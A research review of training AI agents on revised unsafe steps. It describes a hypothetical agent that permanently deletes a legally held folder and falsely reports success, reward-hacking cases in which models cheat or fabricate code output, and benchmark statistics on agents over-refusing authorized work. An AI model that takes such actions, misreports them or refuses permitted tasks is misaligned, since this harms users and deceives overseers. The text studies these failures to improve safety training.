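Safe success rose from 0.031 to 0.281, while task success fell from 0.656 to 0.594. Fine-tuning alone accounts for six of the eight additional safe tasks. The other two are too few to show that preference training helps, especially since Lee and colleagues trained each agent only once and used the same 32 tasks to choose its best version and to test it.

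Results were similar on two larger sets of modified tasks. With an extra object in the room, safe success was 0.051 before training, 0.347 after fine-tuning and 0.355 after both stages. With an unfamiliar target object, it was 0.048, 0.434 and 0.469. Task success was again lower after both stages than before training, by 8 and 11 points. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the repaired actions, however the agent learns them.

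Leaving the critic's feedback in the training context cut safe success from 0.281 to 0.138, which supports deleting the feedback. Using a critic to check each step of an untrained agent's work gave a safe success rate of 0.406, higher than training did, but it requires a GPT-4o call at every step, whereas building and filtering the training data took 1,875 calls in total.

These results come from a household simulator with explicit safety rules and exact state restoration. Most company software has neither. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting examples of irreversible hazards in simulation or stopping the hazards before they happen. They don't claim that the results carry over to real robots.

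They also adapted the method to SafetyALFRED, a set of recorded household runs, without a simulator. They prompted the agent again at each recorded hazard with a hint about the type of danger, and kept its new action only if it matched the correct one in the dataset. Training on 367 of the resulting pairs raised the share of hazards the agent handled correctly from 27.4% to 43.8%. So revision can help without rollback if each example ends at the revised step and the developer already knows the right action. But two of the five types of hazard, spoiled food and falls, produced no pairs.

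### Two safe endings for the same beginning

A model trained on the new suffix can learn different things depending on how the agent continues. *StepGuard* therefore builds two safe endings for each unsafe run. A planning model invents a scenario with a particular risk and set of tools, then writes a plan in which one action is the first unsafe one. A simulator plays out the plan to produce the unsafe run.

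The method keeps everything before the unsafe action and generates the rest twice. In the "Refuse" version, the agent declines the risky action. In the "Aware" version, it recognizes the risk and continues the task safely. The simulator produces new observations for both, so neither contains results of the unsafe action. For the drive run, the agent in the Refuse version could leave the drive 96% full and report that honestly to Dana. In the Aware version, it could move the folder to cheaper storage, see usage fall and report that.

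Each group also includes a harmless run with the same tools. Without it, a model trained on the data might learn that using a deletion tool always means a run is unsafe. A program then checks each run's format and the source of the values in its tool calls. A model also checks whether the scenario is realistic and whether the marked action is the first unsafe one.

These runs train the guard model, not an agent that carries out the actions. When the guard checked an agent's actions on two benchmarks of attacks hidden in tool results, it cut the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, and the agent's average task score fell by only 2.8 points. That is good evidence that the guard can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The experiments don't test whether an agent trained on the Aware endings would continue safely more often.

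An agent may also need a different mix of endings than a guard. A guard benefits from seeing both endings because it has to accept both. If an agent trains equally on both, it may learn to refuse about half the time, even when it could finish the job safely. For ordinary requests like the one in the drive run, a developer would probably want mostly Aware endings.

### Comparing regeneration lengths

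No published study appears to have trained the same agent on the same revised steps with suffixes of different lengths, but several experiments vary related factors.

Yuan and colleagues compared cutting off the bad run at its first error with keeping all of it before the good ending. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 70.7 across the three environments with the early cut and 62.4 with the full bad run. When the agents had to take over failed runs partway through, the averages were 46.8 and 35.7. These results favor correcting an error promptly, but the new part of the record was the good run in both cases. Some of the difference may also come from false observations, since each extra bad step could change something that the good ending relies on.

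SafeBranch compared preference training on whole safe and unsafe runs with training on pairs that differed in a single action. Training on whole runs produced no safe completions on the 32 tasks, while training on the pairs produced nine. But the whole runs came from separate attempts and differed in many ways, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of matching the histories than about the effect of suffix length.

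*Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* found that reviewing several steps at a time balanced error recovery and teacher use better than reviewing every step did. This finding is about how soon to look for an error, which affects how many steps are wasted. It doesn't address how many new steps to train on.

Zhuang and colleagues tested how far back an agent should go mid-task. On 82 engineering tasks, an agent could continue from where it was, restart from the beginning with notes on its earlier attempts, or return to a point it chose. Returning to a chosen point worked best with both models, which suggests that keeping the sound part of a run is worthwhile. However, they did not train an agent on the results.

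The missing experiment would need little new data, because a developer can re-roll each run to the end once and then make shorter versions by cutting the new suffix after one step or three. A separate agent would be trained on each version, including the uncut one. The experiment should measure both safe completion and over-refusal, because the shortest version leaves out the steps in which the agent finishes the job.

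## Turning a revised trajectory into training examples

After a step is revised, the developer must decide what the agent will see during training (the context) and what it will learn to write (the target). The context can include the original mistake or leave it out. The target can be the critique, the corrected action or both. The developer can train on the revised step alone or also on the rest of the run.

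### Training pairs for the drive run

Suppose the reviser has replaced the deletion at step 3 with an inspection of contracts-2024. The critique is, "I deleted the folder permanently without checking whether anyone has to keep it." h_3 is the history before the deletion. The flag is a short message that marks the agent's last action as a mistake.

| Format | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | The original run | Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
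| Corrected action | h_3 | The inspection |
| Explanation and corrected action | h_3 | A reason to inspect the folder first, then the inspection |
| Corrected action after the mistake | h_3, the deletion, the flag | The inspection |
| Critique after the mistake | h_3, the deletion, the flag | The critique |
| Critique and corrected action after the mistake | h_3, the deletion, the flag | The critique, then the inspection |
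| Recovery | h_3, the deletion, the legal-hold warning | An admission of the mistake, then a request to an administrator to restore the folder |

The two formats that start from h_3 alone match what the agent will face in use, when it has found a large old folder and hasn't done anything to it yet. Keeping the mistake in the example gives the critique something to refer to, but the agent then trains on a situation where it has already ordered the deletion. The original and revised steps can also form a preference pair, as they do in Lee and colleagues' work.

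The other steps can become examples too. For step 2, the context is the instruction and the folder list, and the target is the quota check. Making each step a separate example also avoids the false suffix. The example for step 3 ends with the inspection, while the example for step 4 can keep the original deletion in its history, which explains why the quota reads 55%, so the inspection and the deletion never appear in the same context.

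Some developers train only on selected steps. *ATLaS* (2025) fine-tunes agents on the critical steps of an expert's runs, such as making a plan or correcting an error. In a revised run, the agent itself produced most of the sound steps, so it has even less to learn from them than from an expert's less critical steps.

### CAFT

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these formats when they introduced Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in October 2026. They had a student model attempt each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then judged the steps and wrote a one-sentence, first-person critique and a corrected action for each mistake. The expert had privileged information, such as the reference actions and the grading criteria.

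Let k_t be the critique, a′_t the corrected action and ρ the flag. CAFT builds its examples as follows:

- If step t is correct, the context is h_t, the target is a_t, and the weight w_t is 0.1.
- If step t is incorrect, the context is h_t, a_t, ρ, the target is k_t, a′_t, and the weight w_t is 1.

The loss is −Σ w_t log π(target_t | context_t), summed over all examples. The flag prompts the agent to explain what was wrong and then take the correct action. The context excludes the result of the mistaken action, so a′_t is what the agent should have done originally rather than a way to repair the damage. After training, the agent works without flags or an expert.

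Zeng and colleagues trained four student models: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4. They used two benchmarks, WebShop and a combination of the airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench. For each student and benchmark, they kept the runs and the expert's judgments the same and changed only the training format for the mistakes. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

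| Student and benchmark | Untrained | Action, mistake removed | Action, mistake kept | Critique, mistake kept | Both (CAFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
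| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

CAFT beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight settings, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, the average gain was 5.6 points.

In the six Gemma settings, keeping the mistake in the context without a critique changed the result by less than two points in either direction. Nemotron, however, gained 5.5 points on both benchmarks.

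With the mistake in context, training on the critique alone beat training on the corrected action alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average. Adding the corrected action to the critique brought only about two points more. An agent trained only on critiques of its mistakes never practices the right action, but a critique such as "I skipped the required verification" makes that action fairly obvious. It also identifies the rule that was broken, which the agent can apply to other tasks.

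When Gemma 4 31B was trained on its own critiques, it still improved on the untrained model, by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. Training on critiques also beat training on its own corrected actions, by 2.7 and 1.4 points. So a developer may not need a stronger model to write the critiques. However, the critic had access to the reference actions and the student did not. This advantage also mattered a good deal for the smaller students. A second round of self-critique, on new runs by the trained model, raised the WebShop score by 1.1 points but lowered the τ²-Bench score by 4.0, almost the whole gain from the first round.

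Mixing CAFT data with ordinary demonstrations also helped some models. On τ²-Bench, the two smaller Gemma models scored 53.7% and 60.1% when trained on an equal mix of CAFT examples and the expert's own runs, higher than with either source alone. The same mix lowered Nemotron's score from 60.3% to 56.0%.

### How much weight to give the sound steps

Most steps in a run are sound, so they can outweigh the revised step in training. If one step is revised in a run of 20 equally long steps, the 19 sound steps together count 19 times as much as the revision when every step has full weight. CAFT gives sound steps a weight of 0.1, which reduces the ratio to 1.9.

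Zeng and colleagues tried several weights on τ²-Bench:

| Weight of correct steps | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 53.2% |
| 0.01 | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 46.6% | 60.3% |
| 0.5 | 39.4% | 54.7% |

At a weight of 0.5, they believe, the student mostly learns to imitate itself. At zero, every example begins with a flagged mistake, and the student gets worse at the ordinary steps that make up most of a run. The best weight will depend on how common mistakes are and how long the critiques are, so 0.1 is only a reasonable starting point.

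If every example in a safety training set ends with the agent holding back from something, the agent may learn to hold back in general. Training on the sound steps, such as reading a quota or deleting an approved temporary file, could also limit this tendency, though CAFT didn't measure over-refusal.

### Explaining the choice without showing the mistake

CAFT leaves out one combination from the first table, the one where the agent sees only h_3 and learns to write an explanation followed by the corrected action. So it can't show whether a critique helps only when the agent can see the mistake.

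In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent tries other actions at each step of an expert's run and observes the results. The same model then explains why the expert's action was better, and is trained to produce that explanation and the expert's action from the earlier history alone. This beat plain imitation of the expert for all three small models on all eight benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.6 points on a search task to 15 on travel planning.

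The explanations had to be based on what actually happened. On WebShop, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 47.3% of tasks after plain imitation and 58.2% with these explanations. When the model had to explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, it completed 25.0%, probably because some of the explanations contained invented facts.

That is awkward for the drive run, because the legal-hold warning came after the deletion and the agent couldn't have known about it at step 3. The reviser would have to base the explanation on h_3 instead. This format looks like the natural first choice for an agent that will run without a critic, since it includes the reasoning and still matches the situation the agent has to decide in.

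### Masking the mistake without replacing it

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, the masking method that Slinko and colleagues published in May 2026, is an alternative that takes less work because the critic labels a whole coding run in one call and nobody writes a replacement.

In their account of the method for JetBrains, Slinko and colleagues also consider cutting the run at the first mistake or deleting the bad steps. Cutting throws away everything after the mistake, including any recovery. Deleting creates a run that never happened. In the drive run, for example, the quota would fall from 96% to 55% for no visible reason. Masking keeps the record of the run accurate. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report of a large language model, describes using the same practice on coding and agent data so that the model learns to correct errors. The format has therefore been used in at least one full-scale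 training run.

The gains are small. Slinko and colleagues measured the 1.3-point improvement over training on solved runs alone. They also tested masking on unsolved runs alone, over several training runs, and it raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the model resolved from 28.5% to 29.7%.

Masking the harmful steps of solved runs as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. Part of the drop may be noise, but the critic was also wrong about 40% of the steps it called harmful when Slinko and colleagues checked it against human labels. In solved runs, an even larger share of the flagged steps was probably useful. A coding team can leave its successful runs unmasked, but a safety team can't, because runs like the drive run do harm while completing the task.

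There is some evidence that masking works for a property closer to safety. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, continued the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts. Compared with ordinary training on the same posts, masking the toxic passages made the model's internal activations better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones, and the model wrote significantly less toxic text. Penalizing the toxic tokens instead made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, so masking is probably the better choice for a developer whose critic raises many false alarms. However, the experiment tested only the wording of text, not an agent's actions.

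### Adding a recovery after the mistake

STeP, a May 2025 method from Chen and colleagues, combines masking with a reflection and a corrected action after each mistake. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on half of a set of successful expert runs. This agent then attempted the remaining tasks while a stronger model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, monitored its steps and supplied corrections, which the environment executed. They kept 708 runs that recovered and completed the task, then retrained the original Llama model on these and the first half of the expert runs.

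The tasks came from WebShop, the household simulator ALFWorld and a simulated science lab. The average reward runs from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Half of the expert runs | 0.624 |
| All of the expert runs | 0.636 |
| Half of the expert runs and 708 corrected runs, mistakes not masked | 0.665 |
| Half of the expert runs and 708 corrected runs, mistakes masked | 0.672 |

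The corrected runs account for most of the gain, and masking adds only 0.007 on average. The effect of masking varied widely between tasks. It raised the reward on unfamiliar science tasks from 0.576 to 0.660 but lowered it on familiar household tasks from 0.816 to 0.716. Chen and colleagues suspect that the household tasks tolerate more mistakes, so an agent that has learned some wrong actions can try more things with little penalty. The whole method also helped less with newer models, improving on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.013 for Llama 3 8B and 0.006 for Mistral 7B.

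Recovery makes more sense for reasoning than for irreversible actions. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety method for reasoning models, stops the model's reasoning where it turns unsafe, stores the unsafe beginning, and later uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching a safe answer from there. At that point the model has only thought about something harmful. After step 3 of the drive run, a recovery example can at best teach the agent to report the deletion quickly and ask for a backup. That is still worth teaching, because the original agent told Dana that all was well.

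### Whether rewriting is worth its cost

No published experiment appears to compare masking with rewriting on the same runs, but the results above favor rewriting when the runs are the agent's own. Slinko and colleagues trained their student on a stronger model's runs. Even the unsolved runs, without any masking, raised the student's score from 7.0% to about 28%, because it was learning to imitate the stronger model. An agent that trains on its own unsafe runs has no stronger model to imitate, so the new information has to come from the critique or the correction. Masking the deletion leaves only steps that the agent already takes as targets, and CAFT's students did worse when such steps had a large weight.

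Writing the critique and corrected step doesn't cost much. Slinko and colleagues spent $660 to label 5,000 runs, or about 13 cents per run, and AutoSafe produced finished examples for about 10 cents each. The two figures are similar, though they come from different models and tasks. In CAFT, the expert returns its verdict, critique and correction in a single reply, so the rewriting adds a few sentences to a call the developer was already paying for. Re-rolling the rest of the run and checking the result costs more. A developer on a small budget could therefore write the critique and the corrected step, end the example there, and mask the steps where no revision is good enough.

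### From task success to safety

All the agent benchmarks in these comparisons measure task success rather than harmful actions, so the case for including critiques in safety data is also an argument by analogy.

The analogy is closest on τ²-Bench, where agents have company rules to follow. WebShop has no such rules. *NOMOS* (2026), a study of programmed checks on agents' tool calls, points out that a rule violation on τ²-Bench counts as a failure if it corrupts the final database. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules fails the task, so some of CAFT's gain on this benchmark may come from better rule-following. But many violations leave the database intact. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 review successful runs by three models on the earlier τ-bench and found violations in 27% to 78% of them. Some were lapses in service, such as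 ignoring a customer's question, but others were broken rules or false statements about the company's policy.

The critic would first have to flag harm for the findings to carry over. CAFT's expert for τ²-Bench has instructions to pass any step unless its error affects the outcome, and to pass when in doubt. If the desired outcome were free space on the team drive, the expert would probably pass the deletion. A safety critic needs a different standard. It will also rarely have a reference action to compare with, which could make its critiques less accurate than those that helped CAFT's students.

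The agent would also have to become safer without becoming overly cautious. CAFT's students couldn't improve by refusing, because agents that stop early score lower on task benchmarks. But an agent trained on hundreds of critiques about unchecked deletions could score very well on a safety test by never deleting anything, so the test would also need cases where deletion is permitted.

Finally, the agent would have to avoid the unsafe action on its first attempt, with no flag to prompt it. Zeng and colleagues found some encouraging evidence on this when they had the expert watch the three smaller students during test tasks and correct their mistakes. The trained students needed fewer corrections than the untrained ones on both benchmarks, and Nemotron's average on WebShop fell from 5.99 corrections per run to 2.66. But with the expert's help, the trained students completed 68% to 75% of WebShop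 tasks, compared with 80% to 81% for the untrained ones. Zeng and colleagues think the errors the expert missed had become more damaging. In a simulated shop, such an error means a wrong purchase. On the team drive, it could be the permanent deletion, and halving the number of mistakes would not make the agent safer if that one remained.

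## Critic errors that pass into the data

The agent trains on the critic's judgments, whether right or wrong. It learns different things from different kinds of critic mistakes, as these examples from the team drive show.

| Critic's error | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an unsafe step | Passes the deletion of contracts-2024 | To delete large, old folders |
| Flags a safe step | Flags the deletion of temporary files that the user approved | To ask or refuse when it already has permission |
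| Flags the wrong step | Flags only the report to Dana | To delete the folder and then report it honestly |
| Gives the wrong reason | Objects that 41 GB is too much to delete at once | To delete folders in smaller pieces |
| Relies on a later fact | Objects that the folder is under a legal hold | To act on facts it hasn't seen |

### What the agent learns from each error

A bad step that the critic misses stays in the data as a demonstration, and a few such demonstrations can be enough to affect the trained model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that reward language models during training. In one of these studies, researchers fine-tuned six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. During later reinforcement learning, two models began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed.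 The other four cheated little or not at all. Of eight models not fine-tuned on these solutions, two also learned to cheat, but their performance only leveled off.

When the critic flags a step that has nothing wrong with it, the reviser still has to change something, so it will probably have the agent ask for permission, check again or stop. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with CAFT. Their expert model tended to label every step of the customer-service runs as incorrect until they also had it label whether each step was critical, meaning that the benchmark's score depended on it. They then trained only on critical steps. A safety developer has no score to define which steps are critical, so this remedy is harder to apply to the team drive.

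A flag on the wrong step is both a miss and a false flag, so the reviser changes a sound step and leaves the unsafe one. Such errors are common, since even the best critics find the exact step in only about half of failed runs. They can come from judging a step by what happened afterward. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how judging steps this way passes a wrong step if the model later corrects itself, and penalizes a right step if the model later goes wrong. On a drive with a trash folder, moving the contracts to the trash would look safe in any run where the agent restored them before midnight.

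A critic can also flag the right step for the wrong reason. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic giving a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time by guessing, so many critiques reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Checking only the verdict doesn't reveal the faulty reasoning, which matters most in formats like CAFT, where the agent trains on the text of the critique. If the critique objects to the size of the contracts-2024 folder, the agent may learn to be careful only with large ones.

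### How many of the flags are wrong

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 200 runs of ten steps each, and 100 of the 2,000 steps are unsafe. If the critic catches 80% of the unsafe steps and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, it flags 80 unsafe steps and 95 safe ones, and misses 20 unsafe steps.

More than half of the flags are wrong, although the critic judges 94% of all steps correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a critic's usefulness, because a critic that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of steps. If the critic wrongly flags 5% of safe steps and its errors are independent, a safe ten-step run has a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰). For nine in ten flags to be right, the critic could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of safe steps.

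The critic raises fewer wrong flags if it reads only runs where something else, such as a programmed rule, has already detected harm. Suppose the 100 unsafe steps are in 100 different runs and the critic reads only those runs, which contain 900 safe steps. Its wrong flags fall from 95 to 45, while its correct flags stay at 80.

*Drowning in Routine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning for agents. Judging each turn separately can help most when few turns affect the outcome, but only if the critic's error is small compared with the share of turns that affect it.

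The weights in the training loss also affect which errors do more harm. If many situations look alike to the agent, fine-tuning teaches it to take each action in them about as often as the action appears in the data, adjusted for its weight. The table shows what this means for the critic above when the agent is trained to produce each revised step from the history before it.

| What the trained agent does | All steps weighted 1 | Unrevised steps weighted 0.1 |
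|---|---|---|
| Repeats the unsafe step where the original was unsafe | 20% | 2% |
| Takes a needless revised step where the original was safe | 5% | 34% |

The lower weight, which Zeng and colleagues use for correct steps, makes misses almost harmless but needless caution seven times as common. CAFT's format largely avoids the extra caution, because its corrections follow a flagged mistake and the agent sees no flags when it is in use. A developer who trains on corrected actions from the original history doesn't have that protection.

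### Errors that repeat

The calculation assumes that the critic is equally likely to misjudge any safe step, but real critics tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,900 safe steps are authorized deletions, and the critic wrongly flags 50 of them and no other safe steps. Its false-flag rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, so it looks better. But with equal weights, the agent learns to hold back from about half of authorized deletions. If the critic had wrongly flagged 95 safe steps at random, the agent would hold back from about 5% of them.

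No published study appears to have put errors into a critic that revises agents' steps and then measured the effect on the trained agent. In the closest experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models to add and subtract decimals, with a program that rewarded correct answers. They then made the program err in controlled ways.

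Random errors mostly delayed learning, although one of the two models also ended up less accurate when the program rejected half of the correct answers. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. In one version, the program accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and the model's accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the program was correct. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, even though the program accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training. The model had learned to write code that it couldn't run and to make up the output.

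Consistently rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the program rejected a common way of formatting the answer, the model learned to avoid that format and then recovered. An agent may not have such an easy alternative. If the critic rejects every deletion, the agent may have no other way to free space on a full drive.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on revised steps respond to errors differently. In reinforcement learning, the model can discover what the checker wrongly rewards and do more of it. An agent that trains on a fixed set of revisions can't do that, so a sudden collapse is less likely. But random errors may cost it more. According to Gupta and Joshi, comparing several attempts at the same problem cancels part of the random error in reinforcement learning, which shrinks the learning signal by a factor

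J = 1 − (share of bad outputs accepted) − (share of good outputs rejected).

For the illustrative critic, J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the agent would learn about three quarters as fast as with an error-free critic. In fine-tuning, errors do not cancel in a comparable way, and each of the 95 wrong flags becomes a wrong training target.

Most of this research is about mathematics. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and none trains an agent using a checker that makes errors when judging its actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) comes closer. It trains computer-use agents using a model that judges whether they completed the task, and adjusts the reward for the judge's errors. This adjustment suits errors that occur at random. Gupta and Joshi report that a similar correction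 failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers knew the true error rates.

A critic is likely to miss harmful steps when it uses the same model as the agent. If the model doesn't account for legal holds when it deletes a folder, it may not account for them when it reviews the deletion either. The critic then misses the steps that the agent most needs to change. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on its own wrong answers as if they were correct. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with no harmless level.

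Using a different model for the critic may help less than expected, because models miss many of the same problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judge models overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Zeng and colleagues have some indirect evidence of shared blind spots. They trained three small models on a mix of critiques and the expert's own runs, then had the same expert correct the models during τ²-Bench customer-service tasks. The expert made far fewer corrections per run than it did for the untrained models (1.32 instead of 2.55 for Nemotron, for example). But Nemotron's success rate with the expert's help fell from 77.9% to 69.9%, while the rate stayed at 71.4% for one Gemma model and rose by 3.7 points for the other. Fewer mistakes by the models could explain the drop in corrections, but not the fall in Nemotron's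 success rate. A likely explanation is that Nemotron had picked up some of the expert's mistakes, which the expert couldn't detect.

### Facts the agent did not have

Suppose the reviser replaces the deletion at step 3 with "contracts-2024 is under a legal hold, so I will archive it instead." The statement is true, and the action would have saved the contracts. But nothing in h_3, the history before the deletion, mentions a hold, so training on this step can't teach the agent to recognize one. The agent may instead learn to claim that large, old folders are under legal hold, or to archive them without checking.

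The problem remains if the reviser leaves out the legal hold but still bases its choice on it. Let r be the hidden fact and π_R the reviser's way of choosing an action. As *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, an agent that sees only h can at best learn the average of what the reviser does across the possible values of r:

π*(a | h) = Σ_r P(r | h) π_R(a | h, r)

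Suppose an agent deletes a folder at the same point in each of ten runs. The folders are equally old, but one turns out to be under a legal hold. A critic with hindsight flags only that deletion, and the reviser replaces it with archiving. An agent that trains on all ten runs with equal weight learns to archive 10% of the time and delete 90%, regardless of which folder is under a hold. A critic without hindsight might flag all ten deletions as unchecked, which would be better for safety because the agent took the same risk each time.

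*PAST* (2026) proves with a game that a teacher with hidden information can perform perfectly and still teach the student nothing. The student writes ten random bits and wins if they are all the same, which happens on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit the student wrote and answers with that bit at every position, so it always wins. The student sees only its earlier bits, which don't help it predict the last one. To the student, the teacher's answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so training on those answers doesn't change the student.

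The agent may learn to act confidently without the information that justified the confidence, which is worse than learning nothing. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the most frequent artist in a set of music recommendations. With a privileged instruction that names the right recommendations, the agent fetches them, counts the artists and answers in two turns. A version trained to match this behavior without seeing the instruction doesn't know what to fetch or count, but it can still learn to start confidently and act decisively. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) similarly reports that privileged information leads the teacher to use fewer hesitation words, such as "wait" and "maybe", and pushes the student to drop them too. Losing the habit of hesitating is a serious side effect for an agent that has permission to delete files.

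Lee and colleagues saw a related failure in their household simulator. When they left the critic's feedback in the training context, the trained agent still relied on it after they removed it. In one case, the agent cited guidance to turn off a fan in its reasoning, although its input contained no guidance. With fine-tuning alone, leaving the feedback in lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 21.9% to zero, while overall task completion rose.

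A critic that reads the whole run easily leaks details of that run into its feedback. *AHEAD* (2026) has a model review failed runs and write hints about what the agent should have done. One hint is to go to a particular dining table to find an object. The object is there in this run, but a student that learned to go there first would often be wrong in other houses.

It isn't clear how often leaks like this reach the trained agent. *DemoPSD* (2026) argues that they should get worse late in training, once the student has learned what it can from the visible information. But *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no increase during training on customer-service tasks. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model found leaks in at most 5% of the teachers' replies, and the fewest when the teacher couldn't see the answer or solution.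 These figures are reassuring only about facts that the teacher states openly, because a judge that looks for leaked facts would probably pass a revision in which the agent archives the right folder without explaining how it knew which one to choose.

### The benefits of privileged information

Showing the critic only what the agent saw, the obvious solution, makes the critic worse. Zeng and colleagues tested this with CAFT on τ²-Bench. They had the critic review the same runs with and without the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions, then trained three student models on each set of critiques.

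| Tasks completed | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Critic without privileged information | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Critic with privileged information | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

Removing the privileged information lowered performance by 7.5 percentage points on average. This information mattered more than the critic's instructions. All three students did better with a critic that had the information and a minimal prompt than with one that had detailed instructions but no privileged information. Still, even without the information, all three students improved on their untrained versions, so a critic that sees only the agent's history is usable.

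These results also suggest that hindsight did more good than harm in this setting, since an agent that acted on facts it couldn't know would often fail its task. But much of what the expert knew was probably available to the student too. If the reference actions include verifying a customer's identity, the student can find the same requirement in the company's rules. The legal hold, however, appears nowhere in h_3.

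A study cited in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) supports this distinction. It found that training with privileged information works when the information is a rule that applies across many inputs, and fails when it is specific to one input, such as the answer to a single problem. For example, an agent can follow the rule "Check the retention settings before deleting a folder permanently" on any drive, whereas "contracts-2024 is under a legal hold" applies to only one folder. A developer could therefore let the critic use the hold to find the bad step, but give the reviser only the rule. Some hindsight would remain, because the critic may still flag only the deletions that turned out badly.

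Zeng and colleagues took a simpler precaution in WebShop by telling the expert never to use words like "gold" or "target" and to justify each correction from what was on the agent's screen. This keeps the agent from learning to cite a hidden answer, but the expert still has access to that answer when it chooses the next click.

In CAST, the problem affects the critic rather than the agent. The models that label the critic's training data are given the correct actions, but the critic isn't. Saeidi and colleagues say that the labels are often "undecidable" from the information the critic has. In those cases, the critic has to rely on how often similar actions were wrong, so it could flag sound actions that resemble bad ones.

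### Critics that are too cautious

Some models may flag risky-looking actions even when they are authorized. The best evidence comes from AgentBoundary, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in September 2026. It has four versions of each of 1,000 tasks, with the same tools and much the same workflow. Two versions are authorized, one ordinary-looking and one risky-looking. The other two are unauthorized, one routine-looking and one openly harmful. An agent that reacts to alarming words will stop in the risky-looking authorized version and continue in the routine-looking unauthorized one.

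Here are seven of the 17 systems they tested.

| System | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorized tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw agent framework | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

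Systems that were good at blocking unauthorized tasks often failed authorized ones. When they didn't pass both matched tasks, 16 of the 17 systems most often handled the unauthorized task safely but failed the authorized one. But safety doesn't have to conflict with completing authorized work. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the unauthorized tasks and completed twice as many of the authorized ones.

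Yang and colleagues count a failure on an authorized task as over-refusal only if the agent stops, refuses or avoids a necessary action because it misjudges the risk or its permission, even though it could finish safely. Some of GPT-5.5's failures may be ordinary mistakes. But correcting only its reasoning doubled its completion rate to 57.8%, so excessive caution probably accounts for a large part of them.

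The scores are less certain than the percentages make them appear. Human and automatic ratings of helpfulness differed by no more than one point in 91% of comparisons, but the scale runs from 0 to 3 and the passing score is 2, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

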